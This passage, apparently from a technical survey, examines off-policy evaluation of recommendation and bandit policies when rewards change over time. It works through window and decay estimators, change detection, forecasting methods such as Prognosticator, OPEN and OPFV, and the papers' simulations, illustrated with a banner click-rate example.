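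As before, suppose the policy's value moves by at most k per interaction. Suppose also that a single weighted reward has the same variance v throughout the log. Jagerman and colleagues defend this second assumption on the grounds that large importance weights cause most of the variance, and these stay the same as long as the logging policy does. For a long log, the two estimators then have these properties:

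| | Window | Decay |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible bias | k(τ − 1)/2 | kα/(1 − α) |
| Variance | v/τ | v(1 − α)/(1 + α) |

Neither row depends on the length of the log. If 1 − α = 2/τ, the two columns are almost equal, so a window of 10,000 and a decay factor of 0.9998 offer nearly the same trade-off under steady drift. But τ/2 visits after a jump, half of the window's data is still old, compared with 37% of the decay estimator's weight. After τ visits, the window contains no old data, while the decay estimator still gives old data 14% of its weight.

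### The best window

The mean squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. For a window of more than a few interactions, τ − 1 is close to τ, so

mean squared error ≤ k²τ²/4 + v/τ

A longer window raises the first term and lowers the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives k²τ/2 = v/τ², and therefore

τ* = (2v/k²)^(1/3)

With v = 1 and k = 0.000001, the best window is the cube root of 2 × 10¹², or about 12,600 interactions. The standard error is then 0.0089 and the bias is at most 0.0063. Plain IPW on a log of 100,000 interactions can have a bias of up to 0.05.

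Because of the cube root, drift that is ten times faster shortens the best window only to about 2,700 visits. Poor overlap lengthens the window. In the banner example, v is about 0.29 and the best window is 8,300 visits at the original k. If the logging policy had shown banner B only 1% of the time, v would be about 16 and the best window about 32,000 visits. Even with that window, the root mean squared error could be as high as 0.028, compared with a difference of 0.04 between the two policies in the first week.

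The analysis so far concerns the policy's value at the end of the log. Forecasting h = 100,000 interactions ahead adds a bias of up to kh = 0.1, far more than the error in estimating the present value. The formula then gives a shorter window of about 3,100, which reduces the worst-case error only from 0.107 to 0.103. No window removes the added bias, because even the newest record will be h interactions old by then. Shimizu and colleagues warn that window and decay estimators have significant bias when the target is in the distant future.

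### Simulations with changing tastes

Jagerman and colleagues tested the estimators on data from the music service LastFM and the bookmarking site Delicious. In each round, a policy chose one of 25 items and earned a reward of 1 if it picked the one the user had listened to or bookmarked.

To create drift, the researchers sorted users into ten groups by their social connections and joined the groups' preferences end to end to simulate one person whose tastes kept changing. The mixture moved gradually from one group to the next in the smooth version and switched at once in the abrupt version. The logging policy chose its top-ranked item 80% of the time and a random item otherwise. Each of the ten evaluation policies was trained on a different group, so it did well in one part of the log and badly elsewhere.

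The ground truth comes from running each evaluation policy for 20,000 simulated interactions at the moment in question. The table gives mean squared errors in thousandths, averaged over the ten policies.

| Estimator | LastFM, smooth | LastFM, abrupt | LastFM, no change | Delicious, smooth | Delicious, abrupt | Delicious, no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IPW | 6.03 | 7.79 | 1.18 | 0.312 | 0.469 | 0.022 |
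| Window | 1.71 | 3.04 | 1.66 | 0.111 | 0.268 | 0.058 |
| Decay | 1.54 | 2.98 | 1.41 | 0.099 | 0.218 | 0.070 |
| Adaptive decay | 1.55 | 3.07 | 1.28 | 0.104 | 0.230 | 0.047 |

Under smooth change on LastFM, decay halved the root mean squared error from 0.078 to 0.039. With no change, it raised the error only from 0.034 to 0.038. On Delicious, decay tripled the mean squared error when there was no change, a larger relative increase than on LastFM. Both estimators also beat plain IPW after abrupt changes, which violate the assumption behind the bias bounds.

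However, the comparison favours the new estimators because the researchers chose τ and α by a grid search for the lowest error against the simulated ground truth. A firm could not tune τ and α this way because it would not know the new policy's true value. The best window was 10,000 interactions for LastFM and 50,000 for Delicious, so a setting that suits one site may not suit another.

### Estimating the speed of change

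The adaptive versions try to choose τ or α from the log itself. They first estimate k by comparing a moving average now with the same average s interactions ago:

k̂ = (V̂ₜ − V̂ₜ₋ₛ)/s

They then pick the setting that minimises λ × bias² + variance, using the formulas above. With λ = 1, this sum is the bound on the mean squared error.

Noise in the two averages limits how well this works. With v = 1 and windows of 12,600, the difference between the averages of two separate windows has a standard error of about 0.013. If s is also 12,600, the standard error of k̂ is about 0.000001, as large as the k in the example. A longer s reduces this error, but a value that rises and then falls within s interactions will look constant.

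The adaptive versions still need tuning. For the window estimator, a grid search selected λ = 0.00005 on LastFM and 0.00001 on Delicious, which almost removes the bias term. These values make the windows 27 and 46 times longer than λ = 1 would under the cube-root formula. The worst-case bias, calculated from a noisy k̂, was apparently far too high for these data. An analyst who applied the theory as derived, without ground truth to correct λ, would have used much shorter windows and obtained much noisier estimates.

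### Windows that need no estimate of k

Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm avoids estimating k. It compares averages over recent stretches of different lengths and in effect uses the longest stretch over which the value appears stable. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) uses an adaptive rolling window to estimate a prediction model's current error, and applies the same method directly to the difference between two models' errors.

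Estimating the difference between the two policies' values would help in off-policy evaluation too. Multiplying each logged reward by w − 1 instead of w gives an estimate of how much higher the new policy's value is than the logging policy's. In the holiday example, both values jump by 0.05 but the difference stays at 0.04. A window chosen to estimate the difference could therefore keep both weeks, while one chosen to estimate the new policy's value would have to drop the first.

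*Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the window with wavelets. The method converts the sequence of observations into coefficients that describe differences between neighbouring stretches of many lengths. It sets small coefficients to zero, shrinks the others and rebuilds the sequence, whose last value is the estimate. The paper proves that with Haar wavelets, the simplest kind, the error is at most κ times a bound for the best window, without prior knowledge of how fast the sequence is changing.

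The factor κ grows only logarithmically with the number of observations, but it is large. For 100,000 observations and 95% confidence, the formula gives a value above 200. If the best window had an error bound of 0.01, the guarantee would allow an error of 2, which is useless for a click rate, since click rates lie between 0 and 1.

In an experiment on an oscillating signal with low noise of a known level, the Haar method had a mean squared error of 0.068, against 0.511 for Mazzetto and Upfal's older algorithm. When the signal jumped between two levels, and the noise was high and its level had to be estimated, the older algorithm did better, with an error of 0.219 against 0.289 for Haar. Logs used for off-policy evaluation are probably closer to the second case, because most weighted rewards in a click log are zero, a few are very large, and the noise level is unknown.

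### Reusing old data through a regression

A window gives full weight to the records inside it and discards the rest. In *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*, Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023) instead use old records to predict rewards and new records to correct the predictions. They assume the log divides into intervals, such as days or weeks, with known boundaries and no change within an interval. They estimate the policy's value in the latest interval, which may contain little data.

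The method starts with a reward model r̂ fitted to earlier intervals. A doubly robust (DR) estimate that uses this model and computes the weighted correction from only the latest interval is already unbiased for that interval. As in the correct-forecast example, the correction pulls the DR estimate towards the value in the period its data come from, which here is the period the analyst wants to evaluate.

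A stale model can still make the estimate noisy, so Liu and colleagues add a regression. They fit the latest rewards, with importance weights, to the line

reward ≈ β₁ + β₂ r̂(x, a)

and use the fitted line in DR in place of r̂. The new data have to determine only two numbers, since the old data have already supplied the rest of the model. Fixing both coefficients at zero gives IPW, and β₁ = 0 with β₂ = 1 gives ordinary DR. Fitting β₁ alone gives self-normalised IPW. Because the same records serve for the regression and the correction, the estimate has a small bias, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the latest interval's sample size n grows. This is what "asymptotically unbiased" means in the title.

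Suppose the analyst has the first week's log and the first 1,000 visits of the second week, split evenly between the banners. Banner A got 50 clicks and banner B got 40. The old model predicts 0.10 for A and 0.20 for B. The regression gives β₁ = 0.12 and β₂ = −0.2, which changes the predictions to 0.10 and 0.08. The estimate is 0.082, the correct value for the second week. IPW on all 11,000 visits would give 0.18.

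In this example, though, the old data barely improve the estimate. IPW on the 1,000 new visits alone also gives 0.082, and the standard error is about 0.011 with or without the correct reward model. Most of the noise comes from which individual visitors click, which even a perfect model of click rates can't predict. The approach helps more when the context and action largely determine the reward.

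The main experiments used two datasets. One was a YouTube classification dataset with rewards that followed a sine wave plus a little noise. The other was film ratings from MovieLens, divided into 24 intervals of 60 days, with each user's average rating for a genre as the reward. The errors of the sliding-window estimators depended heavily on the length of the window, while those of the regression method barely did. The regression method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time and were narrower than those of the other valid methods. On MovieLens, adding just one earlier interval to a sliding window made its confidence intervals invalid.

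The method depends on correct interval boundaries. If B's click rate drops in the middle of an interval, the estimate averages the rates before and after the drop.

### Finding where the log changes

An analyst who doesn't know when the environment changed can try to detect the changes from the log. *Non-Stationary Off-Policy Optimization* (Hong, Kveton and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the environment stays constant for long stretches and then changes abruptly. At each point in the log, its detector compares the logging policy's average reward over the w rounds before with its average over the w rounds after. It marks the point with the largest difference as a change, excludes the 2w rounds on either side from the search, and repeats until no difference reaches a threshold c.

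Let Δ be the smallest change in average reward, T the length of the log and S the number of stretches. Hong and colleagues prove that if every stretch is longer than 4w and

Δ/2 ≥ c ≥ √(2 log(8T/δ)/w)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the detector assigns at most Sw rounds to the wrong stretch. Each misplaced round can add as much as the largest importance weight to the error in the policy's total reward.

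The theorem's conditions are hard to meet. In the banner example, the logging policy's click rate falls from 0.15 to 0.09, so Δ = 0.06. For a log of 20,000 visits and δ = 0.05, w would have to be about 33,000 visits, more than the log contains. The theorem covers any rewards between 0 and 1, so it is very conservative for clicks. With 1,000 visits on each side, a fall of 0.06 is already about four standard errors.

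A more serious problem is that the detector monitors the logging policy's reward, which can stay steady while the new policy's value changes. Running the detector on the weighted rewards wᵢrᵢ would track the new policy's value instead, but with more noise.

Hong and colleagues also try a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the environment moves between a few unobserved states and can return to an earlier one. The model can therefore pool separate stretches of the log that belong to the same state. It has no error guarantee, but it did better than the change detector in their experiments. In a simulation with five states and a change every 10,000 rounds, policies learned separately for each state earned 0.621 with the hidden Markov model and 0.601 with the change detector. A single policy for the whole log earned at most 0.550. Assuming too few states mixed dissimilar data, and assuming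 too many left too little data for each. The experiments measured the rewards of learned policies that kept adapting once deployed, so they are only indirect evidence about the accuracy of off-policy estimates.

### When recent data are not the best data

Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a formal test of stationarity for sequential problems. For each possible change point, they fit one model to the data before it and another to the data after it. Each model predicts the long-run reward of every action in every state, assuming the best decisions from then on. They take the largest difference between the two models' predictions over all change points, giving less weight to points near the ends, and use simulated noise to judge whether chance could explain it. To find the most recent change, they apply the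 test to longer and longer stretches of data ending at the present, and stop when it first rejects stationarity.

In simulations, the test usually kept its false alarm rate near the intended 5%, and it detected gradual changes less reliably than abrupt ones. In a simulation modelled on a real health study, it raised too many false alarms when the tested period began exactly at the change.

The health study followed medical interns in the United States for 26 weeks and sent some of them weekly prompts to be more active. Li and colleagues used data from the first 22 weeks to learn rules for sending prompts, then used off-policy evaluation on the last four weeks to estimate daily steps under each rule.

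| Specialty | Interns | Change found? | Effect of using only data after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency medicine | 141 | Yes | About 130 to 170 more steps a day |
| Paediatrics | 211 | Yes | About 40 to 110 fewer steps a day |
| Family practice | 125 | No | None, since all the data were kept |

The differences are at most about 2% of the daily total, and they come from a fitted model rather than from interns who followed the rules. The paediatric result is still a useful warning against discarding all data from before the latest change. The p-values suggested two changes, with conditions after the second similar to those before the first, so some of the discarded data was relevant. Weekly or seasonal cycles create the same problem, because last December may resemble this December more than November does.

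### The cost of delay and false alarms

A detector with a low threshold detects changes sooner but raises more false alarms. In the banner example, suppose an analyst compares the logging policy's new click rate with that of the 10,000 visits in the first week. At the usual 5% significance level, the fall from 0.15 to 0.09 has an even chance of triggering an alarm after about 90 new visits. At the 0.1% level, the same chance takes about 260 visits. But if nothing changes, a daily test at the 5% level will raise a false alarm about once every 20 days, compared with once in almost three years at the 0.1% level.

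The estimate for the new policy stays close to 0.19 until the alarm comes. Even after 1,000 visits in the second week, IPW on the whole log is still too high by 0.098. A false alarm leads the analyst to discard good data, and if only 500 visits remain, the standard error rises from 0.005 to 0.024.

Deleting old data after a false alarm increases the standard error, but the analyst can see this in the wider confidence interval, and the error shrinks as new visits arrive. A missed change leaves the interval narrow, so the analyst has no such warning. It therefore makes sense to tolerate some false alarms when a wrong decision would have serious consequences. Instead of deleting the old data after an alarm, the analyst can keep them in a reward model, as Liu and colleagues do.

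## Forecasting a policy's future value

An estimate of a policy's present value is a good forecast only if the value stops changing. If the value has been falling for months, an analyst may forecast it better by assuming that it will keep falling.

### A time series of estimates

*Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems* (Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating the problem as ordinary time-series forecasting. The analyst estimates the evaluation policy's value separately for each period in the log, using IPW or another estimator, and then fits a time-series model to predict the next period's value. Thomas and colleagues call the usual average over all periods "reactive" because it reflects a decline only after it has happened.

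They used ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average), a standard family of models that predict the next value from recent values and forecast errors. These models can also model the changes between periods instead of the values themselves.

*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020), a survey of work at Adobe, describes a large hotel and entertainment company that used Adobe's software to choose which promotion each website visitor saw. The researchers produced a new policy for the company, collected about 300,000 further episodes over several days, and estimated the new policy's click rate for each hour. The estimate started at about 10%, fell almost to zero near the middle of the data, and then rose close to its starting level. A test comparing the first 100,000 episodes with the next 60,000 gave a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻³³, so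 the fall is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers tested the forecasts by moving through the log one period at a time, predicting each estimate from all the earlier ones, and recording the error. The table gives the root mean squared errors for this dataset and for the datasets in the 2017 paper.

| Data | ARIMA | Average of all earlier periods | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel and entertainment company, clicks | 0.025 | 0.036 | 31% |
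| First company in the 2017 paper, orders per visit | 0.00334 | 0.00681 | 51% |
| Second company, orders per visit | 0.000248 | 0.000290 | 14% |
| Bank, clicks | 0.012 | 0.012 | None |
| Simulated car that gradually loses power | 17.2 | 68.2 | 75% |

The bank's data showed little change over time, so the equal errors suggest that forecasting costs little when an environment is stable.

The true value is known only in the simulation. For the companies, the researchers scored each forecast against the next OPE estimate, which is noisy. They acknowledge that even a perfect forecast would appear to have an error, but argue that the noise affects both methods about equally. The noise does add about the same amount to both squared errors, but this makes the relative improvement look smaller than it is. For example, if the hourly hotel estimates have a standard error of 0.02, subtracting its square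 from each squared reported error and taking the square root gives real errors of about 0.015 for ARIMA and 0.030 for the average. ARIMA would then reduce the error by half instead of 31%.

The test has other weaknesses. Each hotel forecast looks only one hour ahead, while a firm choosing a policy usually cares about the next few weeks. The average of the whole log is also easy to beat once the click rate has changed. The ARIMA family includes exponential smoothing, which gives recent data more weight, so the gain may come from discounting old data rather than from predicting a trend. A comparison with a sliding window would have helped to separate these two explanations.

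Some of the evidence doesn't involve off-policy estimation. In a motivating example with three years of sales, probably from the first company in the table, Thomas and colleagues used the logging policy as the evaluation policy, so every importance weight was 1 and the only difficulty was forecasting.

### Prognosticator's regression

Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*, replaced ARIMA with a regression on time. Their method, Prognosticator, fits a curve to the estimates from K past periods and extends it h periods beyond the log:

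V̂(K + h) = ψ(K + h) (ΨᵀΨ)⁻¹ Ψᵀ Y

Y lists the past estimates. The function ψ(k) turns a period's number into inputs for the regression, and the matrix Ψ has one row of inputs for each past period. For a straight line, ψ(k) = (k, 1), and (ΨᵀΨ)⁻¹ΨᵀY gives the least-squares slope and intercept. Multiplying these by ψ(K + h) gives the line's value at the target period. The regression needs only one estimate per period, however complex the environment is.

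Suppose the estimates for three successive weeks are 0.20, 0.18 and 0.16. The fitted line has a slope of −0.02 and an intercept of 0.22, so its forecast for the fourth week is 0.22 − 4 × 0.02 = 0.14. The average of the three weeks is 0.18.

Multiplying out the formula shows how much each week contributes to the forecast:

V̂(4) = −⅔ × 0.20 + ⅓ × 0.18 + 4/3 × 0.16 = 0.14

The first week has a negative weight because better performance then makes the policy's decline look steeper, which lowers the forecast. Chandak and colleagues designed Prognosticator mainly to learn policies that will do well in the future, and they found that this can mean deliberately lowering a policy's estimated performance on some past data.

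### The variance cost of extrapolation

If the three weekly estimates are independent and each has variance σ², the variances of the two forecasts are

average: (1/9 + 1/9 + 1/9) σ² = σ²/3

straight line: (4/9 + 1/9 + 16/9) σ² = 7σ²/3

The straight-line forecast therefore has seven times the variance of the average, and its standard error is about 2.6 times as large. More data reduce both variances, but the forecast's variance remains larger. For the period just after a log of K equal periods, the ratio of the two variances is (4K + 2)/(K − 1), which is about 4.7 for ten periods and never falls below 4.

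Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how fast the policy's value changes compared with the noise. In the next table, the true value falls by exactly 0.02 a week. The two noise levels come from the banner example with 10,000 visits a week. The noise σ is 0.005 when the logging policy shows each banner half the time and 0.04 when it shows B only 1% of the time.

| Forecast for week 4 | Value | Bias | Root mean squared error, σ = 0.005 | Root mean squared error, σ = 0.04 |
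|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three weeks | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.040 | 0.046 |
| Latest week only | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.021 | 0.045 |
| Straight line | 0.14 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.061 |

The straight line is by far the best forecast when overlap is good but the worst when overlap is poor, even though it alone correctly assumes a linear trend. In general, the line beats the three-week average only if the value changes by more than 0.71σ a week, and the latest week only if the change exceeds 1.15σ a week.

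The variance of the line's forecast rises quickly as it extends further ahead, and for week 8 it is 55 times that of the average. The forecast click rate is 0.06 for week 8 and −0.02 for week 12, which is impossible because a click rate can't be negative.

The forecast also depends on the shape of the curve. Chandak and colleagues also propose using sine and cosine waves. In the version that Shimizu and colleagues used as a comparison in policy learning, the waves complete a whole number of cycles over K + h periods. One such wave, with a single cycle spanning four weeks, passes exactly through 0.20, 0.18 and 0.16 but forecasts 0.18 for the fourth week, because by then it has returned to its height at week 0. A parabola through the same points forecasts 0.14, as the straight line does, but its forecast has 57 times the variance of the average. All three curves fit the log perfectly, so the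 log can't be used to choose between them.

When Prognosticator fits a straight line to IPW estimates, most of its variance comes from fitting extra coefficients and extrapolating beyond the data. Shimizu and colleagues attribute part of the variance to the small number of records in each period. But splitting the same log into more periods also gives the regression more points, which roughly offsets the added noise in each estimate.

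According to the 2020 paper, Prognosticator also requires that outside causes drive the change and that every policy's value move smoothly. Shimizu and colleagues nevertheless classify it as a method for abrupt change, because it divides the log into periods and allows a different value in each. The regression can run on data with abrupt changes, but a curve fitted before a jump cannot predict the jump.

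### When the policy causes the change

The requirement that change come from outside rules out cases such as the robot whose motors wear out from running. Chandak and colleagues developed OPEN (off-policy evaluation for non-stationary domains) for these cases. They call change "passive" if it comes from outside, "active" if the decision maker's actions cause it, and "hybrid" if both happen. OPEN assumes higher-order stationarity, which means that the way the environment changes stays fixed.

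Suppose that each day of running lowers the next day's rewards by 10%, while walking does not lower them. The logging policy chooses running on 20% of days and the evaluation policy chooses it on 80%. If the first day's reward is 10 for running and 8 for walking, the evaluation policy's expected reward that day is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6.

In the log, rewards fall by an average of 2% a day. A method that extends this trend forecasts 9.6 × 0.98 = 9.41 for the next day. But if the evaluation policy is deployed, rewards fall by an average of 8% a day, and the correct forecast is 9.6 × 0.92 = 8.83. After ten days, the two forecasts are 7.84 and 4.17. The method would make the same error even if the analyst knew the evaluation policy's value on every logged day, because those values declined at the rate that the logging policy caused.

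OPEN corrects this by applying importance weights twice. The first set works as in ordinary OPE and estimates what the evaluation policy would have earned in each episode. (An episode is one run of decisions, and its weight is the product of the weights of the individual actions.) The second set reweights the preceding episode, so that the change between the two episodes matches what the evaluation policy would have caused. If ρᵢ is the weight of episode i, the expected next value under the evaluation policy is

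E[Vᵢ₊₁ under π, given Vᵢ] = E[ρᵢ V̂ᵢ₊₁ in the log, given the environment in episode i]

In the robot's case, an episode is one day. A day of running gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and a day of walking gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The evaluation policy would be worth 8.64 on a day after running and 9.60 on a day after walking, so the weighted average is

0.2 × 4 × 8.64 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 9.60 = 8.83

This is the correct forecast, although the evaluation policy has never controlled the robot.

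### Removing noise from the regression

To forecast more than one step ahead, OPEN has to learn the relationship between successive values. If each value is θ times the one before, the obvious approach is to regress the weighted next estimate on the current one:

θ̂ = Σᵢ V̂ᵢ ρᵢ V̂ᵢ₊₁ / Σᵢ V̂ᵢ²

This gives the wrong answer because the current estimate is noisy. Squaring it makes both positive and negative noise positive, which inflates the denominator and pulls θ̂ towards zero. If noise contributes as much to the denominator as the true values do, the estimated θ for the robot will be about 0.46 instead of 0.92, however long the log is. The robot would then seem to lose more than half its performance every day.

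OPEN borrows a remedy from causal inference, an instrumental variable. This is a quantity that moves with the true value but is unrelated to the noise in its estimate. The estimate from one episode earlier can play this role:

θ̂ = Σᵢ V̂ᵢ₋₁ ρᵢ V̂ᵢ₊₁ / Σᵢ V̂ᵢ₋₁ V̂ᵢ

The denominator now contains products of estimates from different episodes, so their noise averages out instead of accumulating. Chandak and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and with linear relationships, θ̂ approaches the true θ as the log grows. But if successive estimates are only weakly related, the denominator is close to zero and θ̂ can vary greatly.

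The full method conditions on many past values, because a single value is not enough to tell whether a cycle is rising or falling. It also reduces variance by weighting the squared errors in the regression instead of multiplying the rewards by large weights. Once OPEN has fitted the relationship, it forecasts the policy's value in the next episode, uses that forecast as an input to predict the one after, and continues to the target date.

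An analyst who knows that all the change has external causes can omit the second set of weights. These weights also have no effect if the evaluation policy produced the log, because every weight is then 1. A short live trial of the evaluation policy would therefore provide data on the change it causes, without the noise that double weighting adds.

That noise can be severe. With banner weights of 0.2 and 1.8, the average squared weight is 1.64 for one decision, about 12 for five decisions, and about 141 for two successive episodes of five decisions. The doubly weighted log is therefore roughly as informative as an unweighted log with 1/141 as many episodes. If banner B tires the whole audience, double weighting is unusable, because the preceding episode is a week of 10,000 visits and its weight is a product of 10,000 factors. If each visitor's fatigue depends only on how often they have seen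 B themselves, a firm could instead record that count and include it in the context. A sequential OPE method could then treat fatigue as part of the visitor's state.

### OPEN's simulations

Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN in four simulated environments:

- the robot;
- a car that loses power in proportion to its speed in earlier episodes;
- a type 1 diabetes patient whose insulin sensitivity and glucose absorption move back and forth between two settings;
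- a fleet of four air ambulances serving 34 zones, where the rate of urgent calls rises and falls and frequent use slows the ambulances down.

In each trial they logged 2,000 episodes and forecast the average reward over the next 200. They found the true average by copying the environment as it stood at the end of the log and running the evaluation policy in 30 simulated futures. The methods compared included weighted importance sampling on the full log, the same estimator on the last 400 episodes, and a version of Prognosticator that used sine and cosine waves.

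Weighted importance sampling did well when nothing changed, but its bias grew with the speed of change. Prognosticator followed the trends better, and OPEN usually did better still. OPEN also beat Prognosticator on the diabetes patient, whose changes didn't depend on past treatment, so its advantage there can't come from double weighting. The researchers attribute that advantage to Prognosticator's sensitivity to the number of waves. With too few, Prognosticator missed the trend, and with too many, its forecast became very unstable. When conditions changed quickly, OPEN's variance sometimes made its total error large.

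Overlap was favourable in three of the four environments (the car, the patient and the ambulances) because the logging policy was an equal mixture of the evaluation policy and random choice. Each action was therefore at least half as likely under the logging policy as under the evaluation policy, so no single action could have a weight above 2. The product of the weights over a long episode could still be large, but real logs often have much larger weights for single actions. None of the four tests used real logs, so they don't show how often higher-order stationarity holds outside a simulator.

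### Using patterns that repeat

Some changes are easier to predict because they follow the calendar. For example, a shop can use records from earlier Saturdays to make predictions about next Saturday. Shimizu and colleagues designed the Off-Policy Estimator for the Future Value (OPFV) to use such patterns. The analyst chooses a time feature φ(t), which is a label that some logged dates share with the target date t′. It can be the day of the week, the season, whether the date is a holiday, or a combination of these.

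The method splits the average reward q(x, t, a) into two parts:

q(x, t, a) = g(x, φ(t), a) + h(x, t, a)

The first part, g, depends on the date only through its label. The second, h, is whatever remains, such as a gradual decline or the effect of a news story. The split assumes nothing about how rewards change, because h can take any form. The estimator is

OPFV = (1/n) Σᵢ [ mᵢ wᵢ (rᵢ − f̂(xᵢ, tᵢ, aᵢ)) + Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) f̂(xᵢ, t′, a) ]

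Here f̂ is a reward model that takes the date as an input, and wᵢ is the usual importance weight. The new factor mᵢ is zero if record i has a different label from the target date. If the labels match, mᵢ is 1 divided by the share of the log with that label. OPFV is therefore doubly robust estimation with a second weight that selects records with the target date's label.

Suppose the log covers one week, from Saturday to Friday, with 10,000 visits a day. Visitors click on A at a rate of 0.10 every day, but on B at 0.20 on weekdays and 0.08 at weekends. The new policy, which shows B 90% of the time, is worth 0.19 on a weekday and 0.082 on a weekend day. Plain IPW averages the seven days and gives 0.159, compared with 0.133 for the old policy.

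To forecast next Saturday, OPFV can use the day of the week as its feature. Saturdays make up a seventh of the log, so each Saturday record gets an extra weight of 7 and every other record gets zero. With no reward model, the estimate is 7 times the sum of the weighted Saturday rewards, divided by 70,000, which comes to 0.082. This is below the old policy's Saturday value of 0.09, which plain IPW would have missed because it averages over all days. The firm should therefore use the new policy on weekdays and keep the old one for weekends.

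The reward part of the estimate uses only 10,000 of the 70,000 visits, so the variance is about seven times what it would be if every day were equally informative. A feature that combines the day of the week with the month would leave even less data.

### What the reward model has to get right

As an earlier section explained, OPFV is unbiased if its reward model correctly predicts the change between the logged dates it uses and the target date. Because of the factor mᵢ, the model has to predict this change correctly only for dates with the same label. If next Saturday is exactly like the last one, the model has to predict zero change between them.

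A reward model can fit the log perfectly and still fail this test. Suppose the analyst fits a decision tree that takes the calendar date as an input but not the day of the week. It correctly predicts a click rate of 0.08 for B on the logged Saturday. For next Saturday, which is after the log ends, it repeats the rate from the last logged day, a Friday, and predicts 0.20. The correction term is zero on average because the model makes no errors on logged Saturdays, so OPFV gives the same value as its second term, 0.19, and loses the benefit of matching the dates.

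To avoid this, the model needs the label as well as the date. In an appendix, Shimizu and colleagues propose fitting two components. One learns how rewards differ between pairs of records that have the same context, action and label but different dates. The other learns the effect of the label. They concede that without strong assumptions nobody can accurately estimate the remaining effect, h, at a future date.

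The basic estimator also assumes that the mix of visitors stays the same. An extended version uses a second label for the contexts and applies the matching weight to both terms of the formula. This handles changes such as more pensioners visiting on weekdays, provided the pattern recurs. Density ratios, which adjust a log to a new population, can't replace the labels here because no logged record has a future date.

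### Choosing the time feature

A fine label selects dates that resemble the target more closely but leaves fewer records. Shimizu and colleagues choose among candidate labels by minimising

(estimated bias)² + estimated variance

The procedure estimates a label's bias as the difference between its OPFV estimate and the one from the finest label on the list. In the banner example, using no label gives 0.159 and using the day of the week gives 0.082, so the estimated bias without a label is 0.077. A weekend label also gives 0.082 but uses 20,000 visits, compared with 10,000 for the day of the week. The procedure picks the weekend label because it has almost no estimated bias and about half the variance of the day-of-week label.

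This works if the finest label has the least bias. Shimizu and colleagues say that finer labels reduce bias, but this doesn't follow from their bias formula. For example, a policy's value might fall by 0.01 every month, with a log that runs from January to December and a forecast for the following January. If the reward model ignores time, a month label selects only data from the previous January, which is twelve months old, so the forecast is 0.12 too high. Averaging over the whole year makes the forecast only 0.065 too high.

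The selection procedure would make this worse. If the month label is the finest candidate, the procedure uses its estimate as the reference, and the whole-year average appears to be 0.055 too low. With enough data to make the variance small, the procedure selects the month label, whose error is nearly twice that of the whole-year average.

The length of the log also limits which labels are useful. A log with no holidays has no matching records for a holiday forecast. A one-year log contains each season once, so an analyst can't tell a regular summer effect from what was peculiar to that summer. Seven weeks of data contain seven Saturdays, which is enough to check at least roughly whether Saturdays resemble one another.

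### Simulations with repeating seasons

Shimizu and colleagues tested OPFV in a simulated environment with ten actions and a year divided into eight seasons. They logged 1,000 rounds in the first year and forecast a policy's value in the second. A parameter λ set the importance of the seasons:

average reward = λ × seasonal part + (1 − λ) × remaining part

At λ = 0.5, OPFV tracked the policy's value through the eight seasons of the second year, while Prognosticator made large errors in some, including the first two. OPFV had higher variance than IPW and ordinary DR, but its lower bias more than offset this. Choosing the label from the data worked almost as well as knowing the true seasons. Increasing the number of labels reduced bias up to eight, the true number, and slightly raised variance.

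When λ was 0.2 or lower, OPFV did no better than the other methods. At λ = 0.2, the seasonal effects were still typically about three quarters as large as the remaining ones, because the researchers drew the seasonal coefficients from a range three times as wide as the others. With 1,000 records and eight seasons, each forecast had only about 125 matching records, so the benefit of matching on a moderate seasonal pattern may not have outweighed the loss of data.

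Shimizu and colleagues conclude that OPFV performs no worse than existing methods, so there is "no reason to rely on existing methods under non-stationarity". The simulation favors OPFV too much to support this. According to the appendix, the remaining part of the reward depends on time only through the day of the week, so it repeats as well. The second year contains no trend, jump or event without a counterpart in the first. In the example of the policy whose value falls steadily, where the past doesn't repeat, matching by month was worse than using no label.

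### Later videos on Kuaishou

Shimizu and colleagues ran a test on real data from KuaiRec, a set of recommendation logs from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. The reward was the time a user spent watching a video divided by the video's length, so it could exceed 1. They randomly selected 100 of the 3,327 videos as possible actions. They used each method to learn a policy from records between July 5 and August 4, 2020, then estimated that policy's value from records between August 5 and September 5.

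| Learning method | Mean value over 10 runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| OPFV, label chosen from the data | 1.67 | 0.63 |
| OPFV, day of the week | 1.60 | 0.56 |
| Regression baseline | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Prognosticator | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust | 1.15 | 0.57 |
| IPW | 1.02 | 0.70 |

The two versions of OPFV have the highest means, but the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. If the runs are independent, the gap of 0.19 between the best version and the regression baseline has a standard error of about 0.22. The baseline, which ignores time, also varied half as much from run to run, so a firm that will train and deploy a single policy might reasonably prefer it.

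Nobody ran these policies on Kuaishou in August, so the later values are also OPE estimates, each an average of three estimators applied to the August and September records. They can suggest that a policy learned in July still suited the following month, but they have the usual problems of overlap and noise. The experiment also evaluates the policies, not the accuracy of the forecasts. To test that accuracy, the researchers would have to record the value that OPFV predicted for a fixed policy on August 4, run that policy, and compare the prediction with the observed watch time.

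## Correcting for a known change in the population

The forecasts in the previous section use no data from the period they predict, but an analyst often has the contexts from that period. An advertiser that has tested a policy in one region may know who lives in the next, and a site can see who visits in a new week before trying the new policy on any of them. When only the mix of people has changed, the log and the new contexts are enough to correct the estimate.

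### Young and old users

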